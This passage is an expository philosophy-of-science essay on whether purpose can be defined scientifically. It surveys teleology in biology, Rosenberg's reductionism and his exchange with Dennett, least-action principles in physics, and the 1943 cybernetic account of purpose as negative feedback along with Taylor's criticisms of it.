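# Can Purpose Be Defined Scientifically?

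## The question, its terms and the cases a definition must sort

Teleology, from the Greek *telos* (an end or goal), is the description or explanation of something by the end it serves. People commonly say that the heart beats to move blood, that the cat crouches to catch the bird, and that the thermostat switches on the heating to keep the room at 20 degrees. They don't usually talk this way about a stone rolling down a hill. The philosophical question is whether that difference lies in the things themselves, and so could be stated in physical or logical terms, or whether people draw the distinction for their own convenience. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato and Aristotle. The question also matters to biologists, because they still use teleological language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) counts evolutionary biology, genetics,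 medicine and psychiatry among the sciences that most authors think could not do without it.

In a 2010 online exchange that grew out of an argument over whether evolution has a purpose, one participant held that purpose exists in the observer's model of the world, not in the world itself. On this view, calling a thing purposeful only reports that it stimulates the part of the human brain that evolved to predict other creatures. A mind with different circuitry would pick out different things, so anyone who uses the word must say whose model they mean. An opponent answered that a scientific definition should not mention the human brain, and that Martian scientists ought to arrive at the same definition.

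The opponent then tried to define "purposeful". It might mean goal-directed, which the opponent took to include plants and rivers flowing downhill. Or it might mean pursuing a goal with a mind that predicts the future, which excludes the river but puts "mind" into the definition. When the sceptic asked what a mind was, the opponent described a system with sensory input, motor output, memory and processing, and granted that a washing machine has one. The sceptic replied that the description fits a thermostat about as well. But the sceptical side had a difficulty too. It also maintained that a thing acts purposefully only if it contains some representation of its goal, as a thermostat does and evolution does not. A Martian could check that claim, because it is about what is inside a thermostat.

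Another participant imagined a Martian laying five stones in a row. The row might be a pointer to the solstice sunrise, part of a mating routine, or a by-product of thinking hard about a cure for Martian cancer. The stones look the same in every case, even though a different process put them there. Someone who sees only the stones has to guess why they are there, but that doesn't mean there is no right answer.

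Immanuel Kant held an earlier version of the sceptic's view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued in 1790 that humans inevitably understand living things as teleological systems, but that this teleology is only apparent and results from our limited cognitive faculties.

### Purpose, goal, function and intention

Part of the trouble in 2010 was that the word "purpose" had several meanings. Purpose, in the broad sense, is what a thing or act is for. A goal is the particular outcome toward which a process or behaviour tends, such as oxygen-rich water for a swimming bacterium. A function is what a part or trait is for, such as pumping blood for a heart. A conscious intention is a state of mind, such as that of a person who sets an alarm because they mean to catch the early train.

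Something can have a purpose without having a goal. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, points out that we can sensibly ask what a stag's antlers are for, but not what their goal is, because antlers are not an activity or a process. The evolutionary biologist Ernst Mayr (1992), in *The Idea of Teleology*, also distinguishes a process's goal from its endpoint. A rainstorm ends when the rain stops, but it does not happen in order to bring dry weather. Mayr also warns that biologists use "function" in two senses. A rabbit's legs have the function of locomotion, which a physiologist can describe without teleology. They also have a role in the rabbit's life, such as escaping a predator or searching for a mate, and only this second sense, which concerns what the legs are for, raises the philosophical question.

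Function and goal often coincide. Saying that attracting mates is the function of a bird's dance means nearly the same as saying it is the dance's goal. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave an example in which they differ. Certain freshwater plankton change their depth over each day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them roughly constant, which Wright took to be the goal of the movement. He took its function to be keeping their oxygen supply constant, since oxygen normally varies with sunlight. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely avoiding predators, but still uses the example to distinguish the movement's goal from its function.

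There is a limit to how far this goes. Wright also thought that a function could be a later consequence of the goal, and here Okasha disagrees. Suppose a behaviour *b* brings about a goal *g*, which brings about a consequence *c*:

*b* → *g* → *c*

If *c* helps the animal survive, then *g* also helps it, by way of *c*, and could equally be called the function. Which link in the chain we call the function is partly a matter of convention. Function and goal differ regardless of labelling only if the benefit accompanies the goal without being its effect.

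A purpose can also be either derived or intrinsic. A knife's purpose is derived, because people make and use knives to cut. If a bacterium's swimming has a purpose, no maker or user gave it that purpose, so it would be intrinsic, belonging to the bacterium by its own nature. The distinction goes back to Plato, who traced the ends of living things to a divine craftsman and a good outside them, and Aristotle, who placed the end of an organism's development within the organism.

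One misunderstanding in the 2010 discussion came from confusing the two kinds of purpose. A participant imagined that the whole universe is a computation somebody set up to solve an optimisation problem, and concluded that evolution would then have a purpose. Someone replied that evolution would still not be *acting* purposefully. Both can be right, because the imagined programmer would give evolution a derived purpose, which leaves open whether evolution pursues anything itself. Similarly, a thermostat's buyer has a purpose, but that doesn't settle whether the thermostat pursues anything itself.

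### Why science distrusted purpose

Students often hear that Descartes and his contemporaries removed final causes from science in the seventeenth century. Tugby, in *Teleology*, finds this odd given how many working scientists regard functional explanation as indispensable. Teleological language has nonetheless remained suspect ever since. Mayr collected the reasons in a 1988 book, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces them to four: teleology seems to need a special life-force, to require the future to cause the present, to conflict with mechanistic explanation, and to attribute minds to things that have none.

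Hans Driesch and Henri Bergson did propose life forces, which they called entelechy and *élan vital* respectively. In extracts that Junger (1993) sent to an academic mailing list as *A Selection of Passages from Ernst Mayr*, Mayr says that such names replace one unknown with another and explain nothing. This is a good reason to reject life forces, but not to reject every account of purpose, since an account of purpose need not include a life force.

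People think purpose conflicts with mechanism partly because they fear that it implies vital forces or backward causation. They also assume that any explanation that does not apply equally to lifeless matter must reject physics and chemistry. This does not follow, as the example of a clock and a brick shows. Both obey the same laws of motion, but only the clock has an escapement that needs explaining, and the explanation is consistent with those laws.

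The charge of mentalism is harder to answer. Saying that a plant wants light means using a word from human psychology. Mayr tries to avoid the charge by not using "purpose" and "intention" for animals and plants. He keeps "goal-directed", which he regards as strictly descriptive, but whether it is strictly descriptive is the point in dispute. In a 1958 passage that Hennig quotes, the biologist Colin Pittendrigh had suggested calling end-directed systems "teleonomic" so that biologists could describe them without accepting Aristotle's causes, but the new label does not explain what those systems have in common.

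Later critics added that teleological claims are untestable. Wright's plankton example partly answers this objection. If the plankton aim at constant light, that has implications for how they will behave under a lamp, which an experimenter can test.

Backward causation is not a fatal objection to teleological explanation, though it sounds like one. An ordinary causal explanation cites something earlier than the event or simultaneous with it. A teleological explanation seems to cite something later. If a salmon swims upstream now because of the spawning to come, an event that has not happened yet seems to cause the fish to move.

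When a person walks to a shop for milk, an intention that exists before the walk begins causes it, not the milk they later bring home. If the shop is shut, the walk was still for milk, although the person brought none home that could have caused it.

A thermostat shows that a system can work toward a future state without having a mind. Someone sets the dial to 20 degrees when the room is at 17. A metal strip that bends with temperature closes a contact, the contact starts the heater, the heater warms the room, and the warmth bends the strip back until the contact opens. Each step comes before the one it causes. The 20-degree setting, which is there from the start, helps cause these steps, but the future temperature of 20 degrees does not, and the room may never reach it if the heater is broken.

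Tugby draws the general lesson from such failures: a knife can have the function of cutting even if it never cuts anything, and a cut that never happens cannot reach back and influence the knife. For organisms Mayr puts a program, laid down in advance, where the thermostat has its setting. So backward causation is no objection to purpose as such. It does leave a debt, though. Nobody has set a dial in a heart, and whoever says that a heart is for pumping has to name something present or past that makes this true. (Wright's own candidate was that hearts are there because they pump.)

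### Four ways for a line to be arbitrary

Someone who grants all this may still say that the line between purposive and purposeless things is arbitrary. The word covers four different complaints.

A line can mark a chosen point on a continuum. In many countries people legally become adults at eighteen, and legislators could have chosen nineteen, although age itself is not an invention. A line can also depend on how we choose to describe things. A pack of cards can be counted as one pack, four suits or fifty-two cards, so the question of how many things are there has a definite answer only once somebody has said what to count.

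The line can also depend on the observer's psychology or interests. A dandelion is a weed to a gardener who wants a lawn and salad to the neighbour, and examining the plant won't show which of them is right. Finally, a test can fail to divide anything because everything passes it, just as a parent learns nothing from a school prize that every pupil wins.

The sceptic of 2010 complained that purpose depends on the observer. The river example prompted a different worry, that a definition loose enough to include a river might include everything. When someone asked whether an abacus or a slide rule has a mind, the opponent dismissed the question as like asking how many hairs make a beard, which is a problem about where to draw a line on a continuum. An argument for one of these complaints is not an argument for the others. For instance, purpose might fade gradually from people down to thermostats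 and still not depend on human brains.

### What a definition must do

A definition that meets these complaints must exclude some things, or it won't distinguish what has a purpose from what doesn't. It should also let an investigator identify the goal. Knowing that a salmon's journey is goal-directed is of little use if we can't tell whether the goal is its home stream, spawning or just fresh water.

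A definition of purpose has to allow for failure. Medicine depends on this. *Function and Teleology* mentions the kidney in glomerulonephritis and the myelin sheath of nerves in multiple sclerosis, which doctors regard as malfunctioning, and whose malfunction guides research and treatment. If a function were whatever an organ does, no organ could malfunction. For the same reason, a definition should separate functions from lucky uses; noses hold up glasses, but that is not what noses are for. The philosopher Robert Cummins rejects the requirement that a definition allow for failure, and on his approach a heart too damaged to circulate enough blood lacks that function. The requirement is harder to give up for goals, because a torpedo that misses a ship still had the goal of hitting it.

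A definition of purpose should not rely on undefined mental words. It may use "wants", "tries" and "mind" if they are defined in other terms; otherwise it only replaces one undefined word with another, as happened in 2010. Different investigators, including Martians, should also get the same answer if they know the same facts. If two people disagree about the five stones because only one of them watched the Martian, their disagreement does not show that the definition is at fault.

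Tugby also asks that a theory of function roughly preserve ordinary usage. That is reasonable, but it is in tension with the Martian requirement, because judging a theory by how people speak makes human psychology part of the test again. Okasha finds this weakness in both Mayr and the philosopher Ernest Nagel. They disagreed about what goal-directedness is, but both assumed they already knew which things have it, apart from a few problem cases.

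### The test cases

Eleven cases put pressure on these requirements in different places.

| Case | What happens | What makes it a useful test |
|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | Released anywhere on the side, it comes to rest at the bottom | It reaches one end from many starting points under gravity alone |
| River | Water runs downhill and around obstacles to the sea | It has a reliable endpoint, and people rarely call it a goal |
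| Roulette wheel | The ball always finishes in some pocket | An outcome is certain, but no pocket is special |
| Clock | The hands turn at a steady rate | It has a maker's purpose, and a simple clock does not correct itself when it runs slow |
| Thermostat | It switches heating on and off around a setting | It is very simple, yet it corrects departures from a target |
| Target-seeking torpedo | It steers toward a ship that it detects | It can miss, and a naval officer decided to fire it |
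| Bacterium | It swims toward water with more oxygen | It has no nervous system and no designer |
| Salmon | It heads for its home stream, which has dried up | The thing it seeks no longer exists |
| Heart | It pumps blood and makes a thumping sound | Only one of these effects is its function |
| Evolution | Natural selection produces well-adapted organisms | The products look designed, and no plan precedes them |
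| Person | Someone pursues an aim, changes course or gives up | Conscious intention goes with erratic behaviour |

Informed people disagree about the cases on this list. Mayr thinks it very misleading to class a river with organisms, while Tugby says that the water cycle might well be a goal-directed system. So overturning a familiar verdict does not by itself refute a definition, if the definition comes with a reason that a Martian could follow. A definition that gets every familiar verdict right by listing exceptions is worse, because the list then sorts the cases instead of the definition.

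## Does reducing everything to physics remove purpose?

In principle, a physicist could describe the salmon's journey as a vast number of particles pushing on one another, without using the word "for". Some philosophers conclude that nothing has a purpose, so there is no point in trying to define it. In *The Disenchanted Naturalist's Guide to Reality*, Alex Rosenberg (2009) holds that the world consists of fermions and bosons, the two families of elementary particles, and things made of them. He argues that physics has had no use for purposes since Newton and that physical facts determine all other facts, so there are no purposes in biology or human thought either.

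The argument has three premises:

1. Physical facts and laws fix everything that happens.
2. Physical laws mention no purposes.
3. Whatever the basic laws do not mention is not real.

It follows that purposes are not real. The second and third premises alone are enough for this conclusion. The first is meant to make the third believable, since if physics already accounts for everything, a purpose seems to have nothing left to do.

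### Testing the premises

The philosopher Brian Leiter, in comments on the essay published by the National Humanities Center (2009), distinguished two meanings of "fix". It could mean that each particular event is a physical event, so that paying for a loaf consists of movements of hands, paper and electrons, which Leiter thought fairly uncontroversial. It could also mean that every kind of event matches a kind in physics, so that a physicist could say what all payments have in common. Leiter saw no scientific evidence for this second claim.

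The first premise needs only the weaker meaning, which doesn't rule out purpose. Physical facts also fix which banknotes are genuine, and nobody concludes that there are no genuine banknotes. These facts have to include the past, because a perfect forgery differs from a real note only in where it came from. If some events happen by chance, the laws fix only probabilities, but a random event is no more purposeful than a determined one.

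Rosenberg makes a stronger version of the second premise, that physics has ruled purposes out. Physics did rule out one sort. Aristotle explained the fall of heavy bodies by their tendency to return to a natural place at the centre of the universe, and Newton explained it by gravity instead. But the absence of purposes from Newton's laws doesn't rule out every sort. Thermostats are absent from those laws too, and a thermostat obeys them just as the clock and the brick do.

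The reasoning behind the third premise would also rule out things that clearly exist. Cells and money don't appear in the basic laws of physics, and a single molecule has no temperature. Michael McKenna, one of the essay's critics, pointed out that it would be a mistake to conclude that a car can't go fast because none of its parts can on its own. He accused Rosenberg of a subtler version of this mistake, assuming that something with a purpose can't be made of parts that have none.

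Rosenberg's own version of the third premise is less crude. In his reply to the critics, he accepted higher-level things as long as they are compatible with physics and play a part in our best explanations. Cells and temperature pass that test. He thought purposes fail it because Darwin had explained the apparent purposes of living things by blind variation and passive filtering by the environment, which clearly involve no purpose.

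Natural selection can fairly be described as having no purpose, but that description doesn't extend to the organisms it produces. A process without a purpose could still produce cats that pursue birds.

Rosenberg has a separate argument about people. A desire is about something, and he denies that one piece of matter can be about another merely because of its structure, location or causes. Oedipus, for example, wanted to marry Jocasta and did not want to marry his mother, but they were the same woman. Any causal link between his brain and Jocasta also linked his brain to his mother, so it is hard to see how the link could make his desire about one and not the other. If this argument works, it defeats only those definitions of purpose that rely on a represented goal.

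Some critics objected that if nobody has beliefs, nobody can believe Rosenberg's theory. He replied that brains do store information, though not as sentences, and that neuroscientists should find out which brain states the words "belief" and "desire" roughly describe. This reply weakens his position, because if some brain states come close to what people mean by desires, we could just as well say that neuroscientists will find out what desires are.

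### Temperature and vital force

Reduction can end in two ways. Physicists identified the temperature of a gas with something in their theory of molecules. For a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of the molecules is

½*m*⟨*v*²⟩ = (3/2)*kT*

where *m* is the mass of a molecule, ⟨*v*²⟩ is the average of its squared speed, *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the absolute temperature. This explains what people already knew. Heating a sealed can raises the pressure inside, because faster molecules hit the walls harder and more often. Nobody had to stop calling the can hot.

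According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, vitalists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries held that physical properties alone could not explain the goal-directed organisation of living things. They attributed it to a vital force. Biologists later explained digestion, growth and heredity chemically, found nothing in the body that did what the vital force was supposed to do, and concluded that it did not exist.

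The difference is how much of what people believed about a thing turns out to be true. Richard Carrier, another of Rosenberg's critics, compared him to someone who learns that the moon is iron instead of rock and announces that there is no moon.

If purpose has to be an extra push on matter or a pull from the future, it resembles vital force, which biology abandoned. But people also believe more modest things about purposes, such as that a heart can fail at what it is for, or that a cat will go round a fence to reach a bird. If some physical arrangement or history makes these beliefs true, purpose is more like temperature, which physics explained without showing it to be unreal. We can't tell which comparison is right without testing the arrangements and histories that might make the beliefs true. The word "purpose" may even turn out to be like "jade", which names two different minerals.

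The same distinction helps explain an old dispute about Darwin. His contemporaries disagreed over whether he had removed teleology from biology or revived it. The biologist Michael Ghiselin later credited him with getting rid of it, although Darwin wrote of "final causes" in his notebooks. People who agree about how natural selection works can still disagree about whether it shows what purposes are or that there aren't any.

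### The same purpose in different materials

A thermostat may contain a metal strip, while a bacterium has proteins and a person has nerve cells. They share no special material, so "purpose" can't be the name of a substance. Philosophers use the term "multiple realisation" for the idea that different physical things can have the same higher-level property. Money, for example, can be coins, paper or entries in a bank's computer.

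Temperature is another property that can be defined exactly without specifying a material. The radiation inside a hot oven has a temperature, though it contains no molecules. Physicists therefore define temperature by how the number of possible microscopic arrangements of a system grows as it gains energy. This definition works for gases, metals and light.

A definition of purpose would have to be similarly general. It could concern a system's organisation (how its parts affect one another), its history (how it came to exist or to have its present form), or its behaviour (what it does as conditions change).

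Having to choose a description doesn't make the definition of purpose arbitrary. An electrical circuit can run through copper wire or salt water, but the lamp lights only if the loop is complete, and any observer could check that. Somebody has to choose to examine the loop rather than the colour of the wire, but that choice doesn't affect whether the lamp lights. The choice of description would be more troubling if two equally good descriptions of one system implied conflicting goals, but multiple realisation alone does not show that they do.

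Rosenberg doubts that such kinds are much use to science. The philosopher Jerry Fodor had argued that sciences other than physics discover laws of their own, and a standard example is Gresham's law, that bad money drives out good. Rosenberg objected that these "laws" have gaps, predict poorly and don't last long. He may be right about Gresham's law, but money is real even if economists never find an exact law about it. Still, his objection sets a reasonable standard, that a definition of purpose has little claim to a place in science unless it helps someone explain or predict something.

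### Rosenberg's letters to Dennett

Rosenberg later pressed the issue in an exchange of letters with Daniel Dennett (November 2020, according to Tufts University's list of Dennett's publications). Dennett had long defended talk of purpose in biology. In a passage quoted on the blog Psybertron, he called the biosphere "utterly saturated with design, with purpose, with reasons". According to Ammann's summary of the letters in *On the nature of purpose* (2021), the two agreed about physics and Darwin, but Rosenberg challenged Dennett to name the mechanism by which natural selection turns reasons into causes.

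A bear has a good reason to hibernate, because food is scarce in winter. But changes in its body send it to its den, and the bear knows nothing about the reason. If the reason does not help cause this behaviour, an explanation without it is just as good and simpler. This is why Rosenberg says that Darwin explained purpose away. He regards purpose, like colour and funniness, as an illusion in the everyday picture of the world.

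Dennett agreed that nature never represented any reasons, but said it didn't need to. He called the bear's reason a "free-floating rationale", a reason that exists although nobody has thought of it. Unlike bears, people can put reasons into words, and words have physical effects. In an example of Ammann's, a parent tells a child to eat an apple every day because it is healthy. The sound reaches the child's ear and changes the child's brain, and the child eats the apple. The cause is the spoken sentence, which represents the reason.

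Dennett offers a mechanism for people, and the obvious one for bears is natural selection. Bears that slept through the winter left more descendants, which helps explain why bears hibernate now. The "reason" bears hibernate is shorthand for many past causes.

The blog New Savanna (2015) calls the free-floating rationale an unhelpful reification, an abstraction treated as if it were a thing. Dennett himself distinguishes explaining how something came about from saying what it is for. If the history of bears already covers everything that happened, the rationale seems to add nothing. But a summary of many facts can be true without being a further fact alongside them. For example, a gas has a temperature even though a complete list of its molecules' speeds already covers everything that happens in it.

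Dennett also argued that purposes are real at their own level. He called the everyday picture of the world a "user-illusion", a simplified way of keeping track of what matters to us. For example, dragging a folder to the bin on a computer screen can delete files, even though there is no physical folder inside the computer. Similarly, saying that a person wants an apple leaves out almost all the physics but still helps predict what they will do.

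Dennett's reply shows that someone can accept all of Rosenberg's physics and biology and still believe that purposes exist, but it doesn't give a test for identifying them. A bear and a river may both stop moving in winter, and a Martian observing them would need to know why only the bear has a reason to stop.

### Least time and least action

The second premise, that physical laws mention no purposes, has an apparent exception. Some laws of physics refer to where a process ends.

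In 1662 Pierre de Fermat showed that light travels along the path that takes the least time. When a ray passes from air into water, the straight line between its start and end points is usually not the quickest route, because light is slower in water. The University of Virginia's *Fermat's Principle of Least Time* borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's comparison to a lifeguard, who runs faster than they swim and so should cover some extra distance on the sand.

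Let A be at height *a* above the surface and B at depth *b* below it, a horizontal distance *d* apart. If the ray enters the water at horizontal distance *x* from A, the trip takes

*T*(*x*) = √(*a*² + *x*²)/*v*₁ + √(*b*² + (*d* − *x*)²)/*v*₂

where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the speeds of light in air and water. At the quickest crossing point the derivative of *T* is zero, which gives

sin *α* / sin *β* = *v*₁ / *v*₂

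where *α* and *β* are the ray's angles from the vertical in air and in water. This is Snell's law. Light in water has about three quarters of its speed in air, so a ray that arrives at 45 degrees continues at about 32.

In 1678 Christiaan Huygens explained the bending without referring to a destination, by treating light as a wave. When a wave crest meets the water at a slant, one end slows down while the other is still in the air, so the crest turns. In a time *t* the end in the air travels *v*₁*t* and the end in the water travels *v*₂*t*. These distances are sides of two right triangles that share their longest side, a stretch of the surface with length *L*. So sin *α* = *v*₁*t*/*L* and sin *β* = *v*₂*t*/*L*, and dividing the first by the second gives Snell's law again.

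Feynman asked how light could find the quickest path, and whether it smells the nearby ones. Nautilus quotes his answer as "yes, it does, in a way". The light wave spreads over many paths. Contributions from paths close to the quickest one arrive almost in step and add up, while those from other paths mostly cancel.

vCalc's *The Principle of Least Time for Reflection* asks what would happen if someone moved a mirror while the light was on its way to it, and calls least time a shortcut for certain results of the wave model. The light reflects from whatever it meets when it arrives. If a ship moves, a target-seeking torpedo turns to follow it, but if someone moves B, the ray simply misses. Nor is the path always the quickest possible one. A ray that reaches B by way of a mirror takes longer than a ray that goes straight there. It only has to beat the paths right next to it.

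The principle of least action does for moving bodies roughly what Fermat's principle does for light. The action is the kinetic energy minus the potential energy, added up over the journey. Feynman opened *A special lecture* with an object thrown from one place to another. Suppose a one-kilogram ball leaves someone's hand and returns to it two seconds later, with gravity taken as 10 metres per second squared. For paths of the form *y* = *ht*(2 − *t*), where *y* is the height after *t* seconds and *h* is the greatest height, the action is (4/3)(*h*² − 10*h*).

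| Greatest height (metres) | Action (joule-seconds) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −32 |
| 5 | −33.3 |
| 6 | −32 |
| 10 | 0 |

The action is lowest when the ball rises five metres. Newton's laws, applied moment by moment, give the same answer. The ball starts at 10 metres per second, loses all its speed in the first second, and has risen five metres by then.

The two methods agree in general. MIT Press's *The Principle of Stationary Action* compares only paths that share both end points. So add to the true path a small deviation *η*(*t*) that is zero at the start and the finish. Writing a dot for a rate of change, and integrating by parts, the change in the action is

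*δS* = ∫(*mẏη̇* − *mgη*) d*t* = −∫(*mÿ* + *mg*)*η* d*t*

This can be zero for every possible deviation only if *ÿ* = −*g* at every moment, which is Newton's law for a falling body. The condition on the whole path is therefore equivalent to a condition on each instant.

Pierre Maupertuis, who proposed the principle of least action in 1744, thought it worthy of a Supreme Being. Joseph-Louis Lagrange later called it "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". In *Mathematizing Metaphysics*, Veldman (2023) argues that the teleological reading of the principle failed because nobody could model it coherently in mathematics.

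Glick (2023), in *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, gives further reasons to doubt that reading. The physicist supplies the end point for the calculation, and it need not be special. Modern versions of the principle require only that small changes to the path leave the action unchanged to first order. The action need not be the least possible, so the principle does not show that nature is economical.

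Glick takes the principle of least action seriously as an explanation. The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem had argued that quantum theory removes the principle's teleological implications, because Feynman derived it from a sum over all possible paths. Glick answers that deriving a principle from a deeper theory doesn't cancel what the principle implies, much as identifying temperature with molecular motion doesn't abolish temperature. He prefers to class the principle with the conservation of energy, as a constraint on how things can happen. Such a constraint doesn't give a moving ball a goal, though Glick leaves room for some broader kind of teleology.

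A formula that refers to an end is therefore not, by itself, evidence of purpose. Although a physicist can describe everything a thermostat does moment by moment, the thermostat may still have a goal.

### What reductionists can still ask for

Reductionists are right that two systems can't differ in purpose if they are physically alike in every respect, including their histories and surroundings. Anyone who says that a cat is trying to catch a bird, but that a river isn't trying to reach the sea, has to say what physical difference makes this true. Vitalists never identified the physical difference between things with a vital force and things without one. If purpose is to keep a place in science, it has to be defined in terms that don't refer to purpose.

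Richard Kennaway, commenting on Ammann's essay, complained that saying why purposes are useful does not explain what a purpose is, just as praising cars does not explain how a car works. He proposed defining a purpose as the reference input of a control system, such as the 20 degrees on a thermostat's dial, and noted that the letters never considered this definition.

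## Purpose as control by feedback

The idea behind Kennaway's proposal comes from engineering. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow developed systems for aiming anti-aircraft guns. According to Gary Cziko's chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*, they realised that a machine could do a gunner's job only if it was goal-directed, and that this required negative feedback. A system with negative feedback responds to a gap between its present state and a target state by shrinking the gap. In a toilet cistern, for example, a float falls with the water level and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve closes.

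Wiener and Bigelow joined the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in arguing that the same principle explains purpose in animals.

### The classification of 1943

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow studied objects by their inputs and outputs and ignored how they are built. They defined behaviour as any change of an object relative to its surroundings. This definition covers almost everything, so they subdivided behaviour four times.

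| What divides them | One side | Other side |
|---|---|---|
| Source of energy | Active: the object powers what it does | Passive: a thrown stone, or a bird soaring on the wind |
| Direction | Purposeful: a torpedo that steers toward a ship | Random: a roulette wheel |
| Correction on the way | Feedback: a machine that follows a moving light | Non-feedback: a snake striking at a frog |
| Forecasting | Predictive: a cat running to where a mouse will be | Non-predictive: an amoeba following a source |

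Each division splits only the left-hand class of the one before, so only active behaviour can be purposeful. Behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite correlation, in space or time, with another object or event. For the torpedo, that condition is contact with the ship.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" rejects the view that all machines are purposeful. Engineers design a roulette wheel to favour no result. A clock serves its maker's purpose, but its hands aren't heading for any particular final position. A gun can also serve a purpose, though it fires just as well at random. But reaching a target is part of how a target-seeking torpedo works. In the terms of the first section, the clock and the gun have only derived purposes, while the torpedo, by the paper's account,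 has an intrinsic one.

They also had a reason for thinking that purpose is a "physiological fact" in people. Someone who decides to drink from a glass chooses to bring it to their mouth, but not which muscles to contract or in what order. This is a fair description of human action, but it rests on what people know about their own decisions, and nobody has that kind of evidence about a torpedo.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" sorts predictive behaviour into orders. A cat chasing a mouse has to foresee only the mouse's path. A person who throws a stone at a moving target has to foresee the paths of both the target and the stone, and archery takes still more foresight. A bloodhound on a trail and an amoeba predict nothing, yet the amoeba's behaviour still counts as purposeful. The paper's account of purpose therefore does not require a mind that predicts the future, unlike the opponent's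 account in 2010.

### Overshooting

Feedback can also go wrong, and the authors made good use of this. Suppose a machine turns toward a light, and each turn is *g* times the error that it detects. If *e* is the error before a turn, the error afterwards is

*e*′ = (1 − *g*)*e*

If the machine starts out pointing 10 degrees to one side of the light and *g* is 0.5, the error shrinks to 5 degrees, then 2.5, then 1.25. If *g* is 1.5, the machine swings past the light each time but still settles, with errors of −5, 2.5 and −1.25. If *g* is 2.2, the errors are −12, 14.4 and −17.3, and the machine swings wider each time until it misses the light altogether.

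People with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the head, can show the same pattern. They have no obvious movement problem at rest. But when they are asked to carry a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely as it gets closer, and the water spills. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" suggested that the cerebellum's main job is to control the feedback in purposeful movement.

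The resemblance doesn't prove this, since other faults could make a hand shake. But it shows how a definition based on feedback can allow for failure. The patient's hand and the overshooting machine both miss, but the error still drives their movements.

### What the authors conceded

Defining purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted" as directed to a goal was a problem from the start, because someone could interpret a river as directed to the sea. "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" admits that its definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keeps the concept of purpose because it is useful.

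They also conceded that each division is based on one feature, chosen "arbitrarily" because it seems interesting. They could equally have sorted behaviour by whether output is proportional to input. This second concession matters little because it concerns which question to ask, and choosing the question doesn't decide the answer, as with the electrical circuit. The first is more serious because it makes an object's purpose depend on who is interpreting it.

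Their narrower definition, which was meant to be more precise, called behaviour "teleological" only if negative feedback controls it. An experimenter can test for that by blocking the torpedo's sensor and moving the ship. If the torpedo no longer turns to follow, the signal was guiding it. But they measured the error against "the final state interpreted as the purpose", so the definition still depended on the word "purpose". The experimenter can establish that something is correcting the torpedo's course, but must still interpret what it is correcting the course toward.

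The narrow definition also fits badly with the rest of the scheme. *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* states that "All purposeful behavior may be considered to require negative feed-back", but then describes purposeful behaviour without it, such as a snake's strike, which is too fast for the snake's eyes to guide once it has begun. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that the paper uses "feedback" in two senses: a signal from the goal starts all purposeful behaviour, but continuously guides only teleological behaviour.

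That covers the snake, which strikes because it has seen the frog. Unfortunately, it also covers a mousetrap, since the mouse sets it off. And it doesn't cover another of the paper's examples, a machine set to hit a shining object although it can't detect light. That machine never receives a signal from its target, and it is hard to see how it differs from a gun. It would be better to apply the definition to the whole hunt, in which the snake can miss, look again and strike again.

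### The argument with Richard Taylor

In 1950 the philosopher Richard Taylor criticised nearly every definition in the paper. The journal *Philosophy of Science* printed his criticism, a reply by Rosenblueth and Wiener, and Taylor's rejoinder in the same issue.

Some of the objections were easy to meet. Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, pointed out that a perfectly still object "behaves" if the things around it move, as with a lamp post on a busy road. But the 1943 paper had already called the bare notion of behaviour too broad to be useful, and the lamp post fails its test for active behaviour because it isn't the source of the traffic's energy. Taylor also objected to the claim that a system reaches a final condition. A thermostat doesn't reach one, because it keeps switching for as long as it has electricity. The 1943 paper could have referred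 instead to a condition that the system keeps returning to.

Taylor had a stronger objection to the term "correlation", which the authors never defined. The word ordinarily means only that two things are related to each other, and any final condition involves many such relations. In *A kibernetikai „belső cél" fogalom filozófiai tartalmáról*, a Hungarian article about the debate, Rózsahegyi (1969) gives the example of a wall clock that stops at eleven. Its hands have reached a final position, but nobody thinks that reaching it was the clock's purpose.

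Rózsahegyi defends the paper by replying that the position in which the clock stops has nothing to do with how it ran before, whereas a torpedo's target affects how the torpedo moves. This answers Taylor's objection to the narrow definition, but not to the broad one, which never required the goal to affect anything.

They also disagreed about whether machines have goals of their own. Taylor suspected that people can identify the goal of an inanimate process only by tacitly bringing in human purposes. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that the designer's purposes are irrelevant. *The property of goal-directedness* (Tugby, 2024) recounts their example of a weapon whose organisation directs it to kill innocent people, against its designer's intentions. Rosenblueth and Wiener have the better argument here, because if the weapon turns to follow these people whenever they move, it is pursuing them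 whatever its designer intended.

They were less successful at saying exactly what a machine's goal is. According to Rózsahegyi, they said that an acoustic torpedo's goal is the source of the sound, and that a mechanical dog's goal is the rabbit it chases. They also allowed that a light-sensitive machine could have the goal of seeking or avoiding light. The light is the same in both cases, so it can't be the goal by itself. Rózsahegyi concludes that the goal has to be a relation between the machine and the light, and that the machine's internal structure determines which relation.

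Rózsahegyi then sides partly with Taylor, because people built that structure and only their goals explain its design. That is a good explanation of how the machine came to seek light, but a Martian could discover that it seeks light without knowing who built it.

According to Nahas, Rosenblueth and Wiener's reply also accepted that passive behaviour can be purposeful, as in the movement of a compass needle or a weighted roulette wheel. They had some reason to accept this, because under the 1943 scheme a hawk that soars while it hunts would be passive and so could have no purpose. But the change helped their critic, because if a compass needle has a purpose because it returns to north, a marble that returns to the bottom of a bowl seems to have one too.

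In the rejoinder, Taylor conceded that he had offered no account of his own, and gave one. On his account, behaviour is purposeful when an agent desires something and acts on the belief that the behaviour will bring it about. The belief may be tacit. Someone who sits on a chair that collapses believed it would hold them, even if they never thought about the chair.

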